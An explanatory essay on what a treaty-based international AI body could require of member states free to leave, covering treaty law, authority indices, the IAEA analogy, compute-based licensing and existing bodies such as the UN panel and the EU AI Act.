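# What International AI Bodies Can Require of Members Who Are Free to Leave

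## Consent, treaties and the idea of an international AI body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training that produces them. Private companies build most of it, mainly under the rules of the countries where they operate. Researchers and officials have proposed adding an international organisation, founded by a treaty between governments, that would test frontier models or decide which ones developers may train. States choose whether to join a treaty, and they can usually leave it.

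### What a treaty does

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. It binds only states that have consented to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it, which is the formal confirmation that follows approval at home. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980) says that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, the outside state must accept any obligations expressly and in writing. If forty governments agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, the agreement would not bind a state that stayed out.

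Arms limits are probably the nearest precedent for a cap of that kind. In the 1980s the United States justified its actions against Nicaragua partly by claiming that Nicaragua's military was too large. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, declined to weigh the complaint. The ICJ (1986) held that no rule of international law limits a state's armaments, except rules which that state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise". The judges were not considering AI, but there is no obvious reason why the law would treat a data centre more strictly than an army.

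States can still accept legal limits on matters they would otherwise decide alone. The same judges found no obstacle to a state binding itself even on a domestic matter such as holding elections, but they wanted evidence that it had done so. Nicaragua's revolutionary leaders had promised the Organization of American States free elections, and the ICJ treated the promise as a political pledge with no legal force. Governments founding an AI body could therefore agree to almost anything, including foreign inspectors in their data centres, provided they intend the agreement to be legally binding.

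Customary law, however, can bind a state that never signed a treaty. It consists of rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States lost the Nicaragua case largely on customary rules against using force and intervening in other states' affairs. But custom depends on shared practice, and states have very little of it on frontier AI.

### What an international organisation may do

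An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, for a common purpose. Unlike a state, it has no general right to act. It has only the powers its founders gave it, for the purposes they gave them, a rule the International Court of Justice (ICJ) calls the principle of speciality. The Court applied this rule when the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, given their effects on health and the environment. The ICJ (1996) refused to answer. The judges reasoned that the WHO could prepare for the victims of a nuclear attack and treat them, but that this work would be the same whether the attack was legal or illegal, so the question fell outside the WHO's functions.

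An organisation also has implied powers, which its founding treaty does not mention but which it needs to do its job. An AI body whose treaty required it to test models could plausibly claim an implied power to hold confidential technical material, but hardly a power to ban a model because of alarming test results. The ICJ has said that regulating armaments belongs to the United Nations itself, not to its specialised agencies, which are linked bodies, such as the WHO, that each deal with one field. A specialised agency for AI would therefore probably struggle to cover military models, which rival states worry about most.

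There is no world government to enforce treaties, as the Nicaragua case shows. *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court's own summary, recounts that the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, with a reservation excluding certain disputes over multilateral treaties. When the Court ruled that it could hear claims outside the reservation, the United States stopped taking part. The Court continued without it, and the judges voted eleven to four to honour the reservation, leaving aside the claims under the United Nations Charter. On the remaining claims, they decided by twelve votes to three that the United States must cease its unlawful acts and pay reparation. If a state ignores such a ruling, the other party can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

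### Evaluating and licensing

The proposals for an AI body describe two different jobs. An evaluation body tests models or developers and reports its findings, but has no power to permit or forbid anything. A licensing body grants or withholds the approval a developer needs before training or releasing a model.

The first case is evaluation. A developer might give the body a new model six weeks before release. The body's staff would test it on a simulated company network and record how often it breaks in without human help. They might report that it took control of the network in seven of twenty attempts, compared with one for the previous model. The body's role ends with that report. The developer may delay the release or go ahead, and its government may intervene or do nothing.

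Licensing can start before there is any model to test, because the size of a training run is known in advance. The usual measure is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the run will use:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

Suppose a company plans to run 100,000 chips for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds). Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. If the run achieves 40% of that rate, it will total about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the treaty requires a licence for anything above 10^26, the company has to apply, and the run does not start if the body refuses. The example is invented, but its scale is realistic. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*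 (2026), 100,000 such chips would be about 6% of the computing capacity that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had at the end of 2025.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, since two training runs of equal size can produce very different models, but it is attractive because regulators can count chips. For a member state, the more important difference between reporting and licensing is how much each can harm it. A bad report may embarrass its government and expose some secrets. If a licence is refused, the country's leading company goes without a model it wanted, possibly while a company abroad trains a similar one.

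### Why anyone proposes an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023 by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, was the fullest early treatment. The eleven authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they gave two main reasons for managing the risks internationally.

One reason for an international AI body is that harm from AI crosses borders. A model that helps someone write malware or design a toxic chemical can do damage far from where it was trained, and people can use AI products from abroad. Even a country with excellent rules remains exposed to models from countries with poor ones. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the regulating state.

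The other is rivalry. AI brings economic and military advantages, so a government that restrains its own developers has to worry that a competitor will not restrain theirs. The paper noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and predicted that the pressure would grow as the technology improved. Each government might prefer that all of them be careful, but still decline to be careful alone.

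The strength of this second reason depends on whom a government expects to be harmed. If it expects a reckless training run to hurt its own citizens first, it has grounds for restraint even without a treaty, whatever its rivals do. An international body is useful in the remaining cases, where restraint is worthwhile only if other governments also restrain themselves, because it can check what they do and give each some assurance about the rest.

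Ho and colleagues sorted the possible institutions into four models, each with precedents in other fields.

| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research to draw on; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency | Standards that lag behind the technology; persuading states to take part |
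| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Technology that also has harmful uses; recipients who lack infrastructure and training |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on safety | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory; the ITER fusion project | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from the companies |

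Governments have since set up several AI bodies, mostly with powers well short of those in the second row. The typology is still useful because it shows how differently the four models depend on their members. If a country left the Commission, the scientific findings would be as good as before, or nearly. The Governance Organization is more fragile, since its members accept limits partly because the others do. Its tasks include both evaluation and licensing, which the typology places under a single function, "monitor compliance", together with audits and certificates. That grouping makes sense as a description of tasks, but it obscures the difference between publishing findings and having the power to stop a project.

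*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes several levels of monitoring. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive version, outsiders check whether each country has adopted the agreed rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works this way, and so does the civil aviation body. In the most intrusive, inspectors would visit large data centres, much as the atomic energy agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. The paper warns that states are harder to persuade as monitoring becomes more intrusive. A government may fear that inspectors will pass its secrets to an adversary, or that a rival will sign and then cheat undetected.

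### Why one absence matters so much

Many agreements still work when some countries stay out. If one country doesn't join a climate treaty, the other countries' cuts still reduce emissions. A missing country can do more damage to an agreement on frontier AI, because so few places produce it.

Most AI computing power is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, put the US share of AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% as of October 2026. China had about 10%, including chips it makes itself. The Chinese figure is less certain because it draws on customs records, which are unreliable for smuggled chips, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025.

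The companies are also few. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, all American, as the five developers with the most compute. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though the estimate's author calls it tentative. Much of the rest also has American owners. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025.

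The United States and China are much closer in the quality of their models. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, in *Inside the AI Index* (2026), found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A year earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had briefly matched the top American model. Quartz, covering the same survey, reported that the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. When the writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch's database of notable models in August 2026, the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

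Without the United States, a licensing body would fail because it would have no authority over the five best-equipped developers or most of the world's AI chips. Without China, it would still cover most of the industry, but American negotiators would be accepting limits that their closest competitor had escaped. With a lead of a few per cent, they would find that hard to justify at home, so the body may never be created, or may lose the United States soon after.

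Concentration has an upside, because two governments can strike a bargain more easily than two hundred. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* allows that a small group of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first, but cautions that a club formed early may find it harder to enlist other countries later. A few outsiders also have leverage through the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Japan and the Netherlands have joined the United States in restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China.

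A two-country agreement will soon cover a smaller share of the companies able to train a given model. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of any fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. A model that only a handful of American and Chinese companies can afford today could cost a hundredth as much in four years. Companies in many countries that had no reason to join the original agreement could then afford to train it. The case for a small membership is therefore strongest for the newest models and weakens as they age.

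*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If a crisis did bring the United States and China into the same organisation, they would still be free to leave once it had passed, and the organisation's rules would have to account for that.

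## Authority, independence and bindingness

Governments that set up an international body must decide who controls its decisions and how far those decisions bind members. These two choices are separate. For example, scientists on an expert panel may be free to publish whatever they like and still have no power over anyone. A council may be able to issue binding orders, but only after every government has approved them.

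Independence, which much of the literature calls autonomy, is the degree to which a body can make decisions without any single member controlling it. Bindingness is the degree to which the body's rules and decisions reduce its members' freedom to choose their own policy. Authority is the recognised right to make binding decisions and competent judgments. A body needs some independence and some bindingness to have authority.

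Suppose twelve governments appoint a panel of scientists to test frontier models. The scientists serve fixed terms, and no government can dismiss them or block their reports. This makes the panel very independent, but its reports are not binding, so no government has to act on the results. Longer terms would make the panel more independent without giving it more authority.

Suppose twelve governments form a council that can set legally binding limits on training runs, but only by unanimous vote. Any member can block a limit. The council would have more authority if eight votes were enough, because it could then bind a government that voted against the limit.

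Authority also depends on recognition. In *The International Authority Database*, the political scientists Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021) follow the sociologist Max Weber in holding that people who recognise an authority defer to its judgment without needing force or persuasion. States are rarely forced into international organisations, so Zürn and his colleagues treat founding, joining and maintaining an organisation, and assigning it tasks, as signs that states recognise its authority. This lets the researchers infer authority from treaties and rule books.

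### Scoring authority from the rule book

The database scores 34 international organisations year by year between 1920 and 2013. The researchers chose them from a population of 174 to match its mix of regions and subjects, but deliberately included some of the better-known ones. They scored each organisation separately on seven policy functions, using more than a thousand legal documents and a list of over a hundred items.

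| Policy function | More independent when | More binding when | Average authority (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Staff and outsiders can propose items, as well as states | Changing an item is harder than proposing it | 0.45 |
| Norm interpretation | Courts, rather than member states, settle disputes | Rulings are binding and hard to appeal | 0.37 |
| Rule making | No single state can control the outcome | Rules bind directly, without ratification | 0.32 |
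| Knowledge generation | The body gathers its own data | Findings reach the policy agenda automatically and circulate widely | 0.27 |
| Enforcement | International officials, rather than members, impose sanctions | The available sanctions are heavier | 0.17 |
| Monitoring | Dedicated international staff do the checking | Inspectors can visit sites | 0.14 |
| Evaluation | The body appoints its own reviewers | Their proposals for internal reform reach the agenda | 0.02 |

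"Evaluation" here means reviewing the organisation's own work. An AI evaluation body, which tests models, would mostly do what the table calls monitoring and knowledge generation.

The independence score depends on who decides and by what vote. Of the nine combinations, an assembly of all members that needs unanimity ranks lowest, and an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court, that decides by simple majority ranks highest. Who decides matters more than the voting rule. A governing body of only some members ranks above any full assembly, even if the governing body needs unanimity, because states without a seat have no vote. This ranking makes sense for an average member, but a state with a permanent seat on a board that needs unanimity keeps its veto. The United States and China would presumably both insist on such a seat in an AI body.

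For rule making, the bindingness score has three levels: no binding rules, rules that bind a state only on some condition, such as ratification, and rules that bind directly. Zürn and colleagues rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and combine them with a geometric mean:

authority in one function = √(independence × bindingness)

The authority score is the geometric mean of independence and bindingness, on the view that both are necessary and a high score on one cannot make up for a lack of the other. A body with an independence of 0.9 and a bindingness of 0.05 has the same simple average, 0.475, as a body with scores of 0.5 and 0.45, but their geometric means are 0.21 and 0.47. If the first body's bindingness fell to zero, its simple average would fall only to 0.45, but its authority would fall to zero.

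An additive index can produce odd results. The index in *Measuring Delegation* (Brown 2009) adds points for an organisation's services, resources and freedom from oversight, to capture the different routes by which states hand over power. In 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, earned 4.96 points for the size of its administrative budget. That is almost as many as the five points available for enforcement, even to an organisation that can coerce states on its own.

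After multiplying within each function, Zürn and colleagues add the seven results with equal weights and rescale the total. An organisation could therefore score fairly well through agenda setting and research, without any power to inspect or punish. In 2010 the average total was 0.27. The European Union scored 0.70, the United Nations 0.62 and the IMF 0.54, while the Arab Maghreb Union and the Commonwealth Secretariat scored zero.

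### The climate panel, NATO and Resolution 1540

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, is the database's example of independence without bindingness. It has considerable freedom in developing its recommendations, but no state has to follow them. Its independence is limited, since governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The panel can be useful without authority because governments can choose to act on its findings.

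NATO, the military alliance, illustrates the opposite combination. Zürn and colleagues describe its decisions as highly binding, but it can take none without the consensus of all its members. By their definition a body that depends fully on consensus has no authority, however strong its commitments. Yet in their ranking for 2010 NATO comes 19th of 33 organisations, well above the bottom. The likely explanation is that the total covers seven functions and the national veto is weaker in some of them. (Elsewhere the same article places NATO in the lowest quarter of the sample, which does not fit a 19th place.)

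Consensus would be the easiest voting rule for governments to accept in an AI body, because none of them could be outvoted. It would also let any member block the body from refusing a licence to that member's leading company.

Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, had both properties. It obliges every UN member to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Only the Council's fifteen members could vote on it, and it bound the other states without their ratification. All fifteen voted in favour, but the rules required only nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

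Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block it with a veto, so the Council is independent only of the other 188 UN members. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, both have a veto. The Council could in principle impose limits on frontier AI on almost the whole world, but it could not impose them on either of these two countries without that country's consent.

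### The nuclear agency, function by function

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has had two policymaking organs since its founding, a General Conference of all members and a smaller Board of Governors. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiation over who sits on the Board, which suggests that governments value a seat highly. The Board has 35 members and settles most questions by simple majority. That places it sixth of the nine steps on the independence scale, above any full assembly.

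Zürn and colleagues did not include the Agency in their sample. A rough application of their seven functions to its Statute and practice looks like this:

| Function | Who acts | Effect on members | Rough authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Secretariat and Board prepare most business | Members can still change it | Medium |
| Rule making | Board approves safety standards and inspection agreements | Standards are mostly advisory; agreements bind the states that conclude them | Medium |
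| Monitoring | The Agency's own inspectors | Regular visits to nuclear sites | High |
| Norm interpretation | Board judges whether a state has complied | An official finding, which the state may dispute | Medium |
| Enforcement | Board and General Conference | Loss of assistance or membership rights; referral to the Security Council | Low |
| Knowledge generation | Secretariat and its laboratories | Technical findings inform the Board's decisions | Medium to high |
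| Evaluation | Internal reviewers | Advice on the Agency's own work | Low |

Even monitoring, which scores high, depends on the state's consent. Inspectors work under an agreement between the state and the Agency, and their wider rights to look for undeclared activity come from an additional protocol, which the state may decline.

The low score for enforcement is more debatable. Brown gives zero to a body that cannot impose penalties, two points for the power to deny membership benefits, three for proposing sanctions, four for ordering compulsory ones and five for an independent capacity to coerce. He treats the IAEA as a body whose monitoring supports real enforcement powers, and on paper he has a case, since it can cut off technical assistance. But a state that needs no assistance loses little, and any heavier penalty has to come from elsewhere, as it did with Iran. In February 2006 the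 Board voted by 27 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July and imposed sanctions in December because it had not stopped. Inspectors supplied much of the evidence, but governments, five of them with vetoes, decided how to respond.

These scores involve a lot of judgement. Brown gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites under a treaty, four of seven points for monitoring and all five for enforcement. Yet a few pages earlier he lists it, with the IPCC, among the bodies that monitor but do not enforce.

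### Inspection and punishment come last

States have been more willing to let international bodies set agendas and settle disputes than to let them inspect or punish. Average authority in the database is 0.14 for monitoring and 0.17 for enforcement, compared with 0.45 for agenda setting. Monitoring and enforcement authority also grew slowly over the century, while authority over agendas, rules and disputes grew considerably.

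The averages cover all the years in the data, so they probably understate what recent organisations can do. Monitoring and enforcement each reached the maximum score in at least one organisation at some point, so strong inspection and strong enforcement are possible, if rare. Zürn and colleagues were somewhat surprised that monitoring scored even lower than enforcement, but the difference matters little because it is small and there is no common unit for comparing an intrusive inspection with a heavy sanction.

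The weakness of monitoring is a reason for caution about AI proposals, which often treat testing as the modest first step and licensing as the ambitious one. States' reactions may depend on the purpose of the test. A body that tests a model to find out whether it can design a toxin is generating knowledge, a function for which the average is 0.27. If it runs the same test to check whether a company has broken an agreed limit, it is monitoring compliance. A government might welcome the first test and resist the second, even though both would involve the same staff and equipment and put the same secrets at risk.

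The subject of an agreement also seems to matter. In the 2010 scores, the International Coffee Organization and the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization were well above the median, while the security organisations scored low. The researchers suggest that states are more reluctant to hand over authority in military matters. The sample includes only three security organisations, so the evidence is weak, though the pattern is what one would expect. Frontier AI is a commercial product with military uses, so governments could treat it as either a commercial or a military matter.

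### Delegation, pooling and legalisation

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, instead divide authority into delegation and pooling. States delegate when they hand tasks to an independent agent, for example by letting an AI body's inspectors choose which data centre to visit. They pool authority when they decide together and give up the national veto, for example by letting a majority of governments set the limit on training runs.

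A government that delegates authority to an agent risks the agent pursuing its own agenda, and one that accepts majority voting risks being outvoted. Hooghe and Marks argue that states delegate mainly to make cooperation easier, since it gets harder as organisations grow and take on more subjects. By that reasoning, a two-country agreement on AI would need little delegation, though rivals who distrust each other may still want neutral inspectors.

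*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) turns the distinction into annual scores for 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) describes a later release that extends the scores to 2019 and covers the IAEA, NATO and the United Nations.

Their Measure of International Authority and the database of Zürn and colleagues sometimes differ sharply. In the 2010 rankings of the 33 organisations that appear in both, the United Nations is second in the database but 19th for delegation and seventh for pooling in the Measure. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is 16th in the database, 26th for delegation and first for pooling. Much of the difference comes from what each team chose to examine. The Measure concentrates on an organisation's internal business, such as admitting members, passing the budget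 and dealing with members that do not pay, while the database concentrates on its power over members' policies. The United Nations can impose sanctions on a state that defies a binding resolution, a power that counts heavily in the database but hardly at all in the Measure.

The database's approach suits an AI body better, because a body whose members set its budget by majority vote could score well for pooling without having any say over which models companies train.

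*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international rules rather than organisations. It scores each arrangement on obligation (whether it is legally binding), precision (how clearly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether third parties may interpret and apply it). Obligation is close to bindingness, delegation overlaps with independence, and precision is an additional criterion.

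How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much it leaves to a third party can vary separately. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and detailed, but left almost nothing for a third party to decide. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise and explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and governments added precise rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Governments could build an AI treaty in the same order, starting with a binding general commitment and adding numerical limits later.

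Precision and strictness are different, though easy to confuse. A ban on training models with more than 10^30 operations would be perfectly precise but would restrain no one at present. A rule that developers must take reasonable care is vague, but a bold court could interpret it strictly.

Precision can also limit the body that applies the rules. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, observe that a precise agreement is more legalised but may delegate less, because it leaves less to interpret. Abbott and colleagues give an example from the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court, where the United States asked for exact definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice when setting a compute threshold. If they write the threshold into the treaty, governments know what they have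 agreed to, but it will soon be out of date. Letting the body adjust the threshold allows it to keep up with the technology, but then each government is accepting limits it has not seen.

### Binding decisions that nobody can enforce

Enforceability is another separate property. A binding decision is enforceable if someone can make a disobedient member comply, or at least penalize it for refusing. The International Court of Justice's 1986 order in the Nicaragua case was binding, but the United States could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce it.

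In 2010, a state that lost a case in many international organisations had a clear legal duty to comply but faced no formal consequence if it did nothing. The opening chapter of *International Authority* (2017), the book on the Measure, breaks dispute settlement into seven features and counts how many of the 76 organisations had each that year. About 57% had some system of binding rulings. Only 26% offered a remedy, meaning that other members could retaliate with the organisation's permission or that domestic courts had to apply the ruling.

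A formal remedy may not achieve much either. Brown separates the enforcement powers a body has the right to use from the effect of using them. A body that can itself punish a state is in a stronger position than one that must ask its members to do it. Each member may prefer that the others bear the expense, particularly if the offender is a major trading partner. If an AI body authorised sanctions against the United States for an unlicensed training run, it is not obvious who would apply them.

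Abbott and colleagues deliberately left coercive enforcement out of their definition of legalisation because almost no international institution would meet that requirement. They also left out compliance, so that researchers could test whether states comply more with more legalised rules. Binding law still has some effect without coercive enforcement. A state that breaks it owes reparation and has to defend itself with legal arguments instead of just citing its interests. The injured state may also take limited countermeasures. These consequences matter, although a government that thinks its security is at stake may well decide to accept them.

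Ignoring an international body can also hurt a member when the legal obligation is weak. Abbott and colleagues rate the IMF low on obligation, and under one of its central articles members need only "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Zürn and colleagues rank it fourth of 33, partly because its loans come with conditions and close monitoring. A country that needs the money has a strong reason to meet those conditions, whatever its legal duties, but one that doesn't need a loan can ignore most of what the IMF recommends.

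### What the scores leave out

All these scores are based mainly on written rules. *International Authority* compares this to recording the speed limit rather than how many people are speeding. It defends the choice by arguing that anyone can check a written rule, and that unwritten understandings tend to fail when states disagree. For example, in 1966 the members of the European Communities informally agreed that a government could veto a decision affecting its vital national interest. When Margaret Thatcher tried to use that veto on farm prices in 1982, the other governments refused to accept it.

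For a body whose members are free to leave, the more serious omission is withdrawal from the whole organisation. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), the second chapter of the same book, lists the decisions that the researchers coded, from admitting and suspending members to setting policy, but withdrawal is not among them. The researchers did record whether a member could opt out of a particular decision. Two licensing bodies with otherwise identical rules would get the same score even if one let its members leave after thirty days and the other held them for ten years. That difference would matter a great deal to a government whose leading company had just been refused a licence.

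*International Authority* holds that an organisation can have authority over a state that keeps the legal right to leave it. Its example is Britain's argument over membership of the European Union. Opponents said that the EU undermined Parliament's authority, and some defenders replied that Parliament was still sovereign. The chapter agrees with the opponents about the meaning of authority. EU law bound Britain while it was a member, and the possibility of leaving did not change what it had to do in the meantime.

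Leaving ease of exit out of the authority score seems right as a matter of definition. It also lets researchers use the score to test whether authority drives members away, which is one of the uses that Zürn and colleagues propose for their data. But a high score then describes a body's power over a state only while the state remains a member. Brown makes the same point about delegation, which in his view is never permanent, though it can be easier or harder to take back.

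Abbott and colleagues come closest to including exit in a measure of obligation. They treat escape clauses as softening an obligation, including the supreme-interests clause found in most arms control treaties. That clause lets a party withdraw if, in its sole judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Yet Abbott and colleagues still classify the US–Soviet arms control treaties as high in obligation.

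Easy exit may also weaken a body before anyone leaves. *International Authority* notes that governments may avoid outvoting one another for fear that a group that keeps losing will become disaffected and leave, although the same chapter reports that between 10% and 20% of EU legislation since the late 1980s has passed over formal opposition. The same fear might keep members of an AI body from ever refusing a licence to an American or Chinese company. The power to refuse would remain in the treaty and still count in full towards the body's authority.

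## The powers of existing and proposed AI bodies

No international body can currently refuse a licence to a frontier AI developer. Most existing bodies collect evidence, compare testing methods or give governments a place to talk. The European Union can fine developers and order models off its market, but neither the United States nor China belongs to it. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create much stronger powers.

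### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's work and exchange experience.

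The panel's forty experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). They serve as individuals rather than as government delegates. The Secretary-General proposes the candidates, the General Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. No single government can control such a panel, but the Assembly will choose the next one, so a majority of governments could replace experts whose findings they disliked.

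The panel is independent but has no power over anyone. Its reports are meant to inform policy, not prescribe it. Its experts mostly review existing research and do not test models, so it is not an evaluation body in the full sense. It also has no right to see results that developers keep secret. On 21 September 2026 it released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. Secretary-General António Guterres could not require experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, but he encouraged them to, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

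The Global Dialogue is weaker still. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs and takes no decisions that bind governments. A government that dislikes the discussion can send no one, so it doesn't have to withdraw from anything. Neither body's remit includes military AI.

### The network of national institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them better. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China was not a founder. Scholefield, Martin and Barten noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that China had no official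 national institute, although other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

The network is based on a joint statement, not a treaty, and has no inspectors of its own. National institutes test the models, usually with the developer's agreement. For example, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

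Some tests require security-cleared staff and access to a model's inner workings. An institute may be able to run these only on models developed in its own country, so the other members would have to accept its results. If the French government wanted to know whether an American model could help someone design a pathogen, it might have to rely on an institute that answers to the American government. The network therefore has little independence in the most sensitive tests.

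### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Scholefield and colleagues call the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States, which is not a member, signed on the day the convention opened for signature, but would be bound only if it ratified. China took no part in the negotiations.

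Parties must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and addressing the risks through other measures. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research and development, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A frontier training run is research and development, so the convention would rarely apply to a model before someone started to use it.

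Each party must consider whether to ban uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, but it decides for itself. Parties report within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on what they have done. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments that have ratified the convention, discusses it and can recommend how to interpret it. The Conference cannot send inspectors or impose penalties, and parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

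A party can denounce the convention at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect roughly three months later. Few governments would have much reason to leave, because one that finds an obligation burdensome can usually choose a milder way of meeting it. This flexibility probably matters more than the short notice period.

### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Mills reports that it launched a year later with 29 signatory countries, a figure that comes from a small specialist news site and needs confirming. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show who votes, whether decisions bind members or how many of the 29 have ratified anything. Without the United States, the organisation would cover at most the smaller of the two leading AI industries.

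### The European Union's power to fine

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, without any further decision by the member states. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

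The provider must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It does not need the Commission's permission to continue training.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

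The European Commission comes closer to being a licensing body than any other existing AI regulator with an international membership. Commissioners may not take instructions from governments, and they can decide by majority. But the Commission acts mainly after a model has been trained or released. It might never have authority over a dangerous model that a company trained outside the EU and kept for its own use.

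EU members have transferred control of their common market to EU institutions over decades, and the AI Act builds on that transfer. The Act gives the European Commission power over American companies that want European customers, but not over the American government. The Commission could not order the United States to pause a military training run, and the Act also exempts military and national-security uses.

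### What twenty countries asked for

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by political leaders. It asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to accept independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

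Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement's wording supports only part of the comparison. The IAEA sends its own inspectors, whereas an institution that "enables" verification might only agree on methods for states to use on each other. The institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the statement doesn't specify whether that meeting could make any decisions.

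The world leaders' statement creates no agency and specifies no threshold, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also does not use the word "binding", although the German-language report by cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, described the proposed standards that way. A body that only carried out evaluations and held a conference could satisfy the request in full.

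Twenty-two people signed at the launch. They were the President of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) Britain and France did not sign, and neither did the United States and China, the two countries with most of the world's AI compute.

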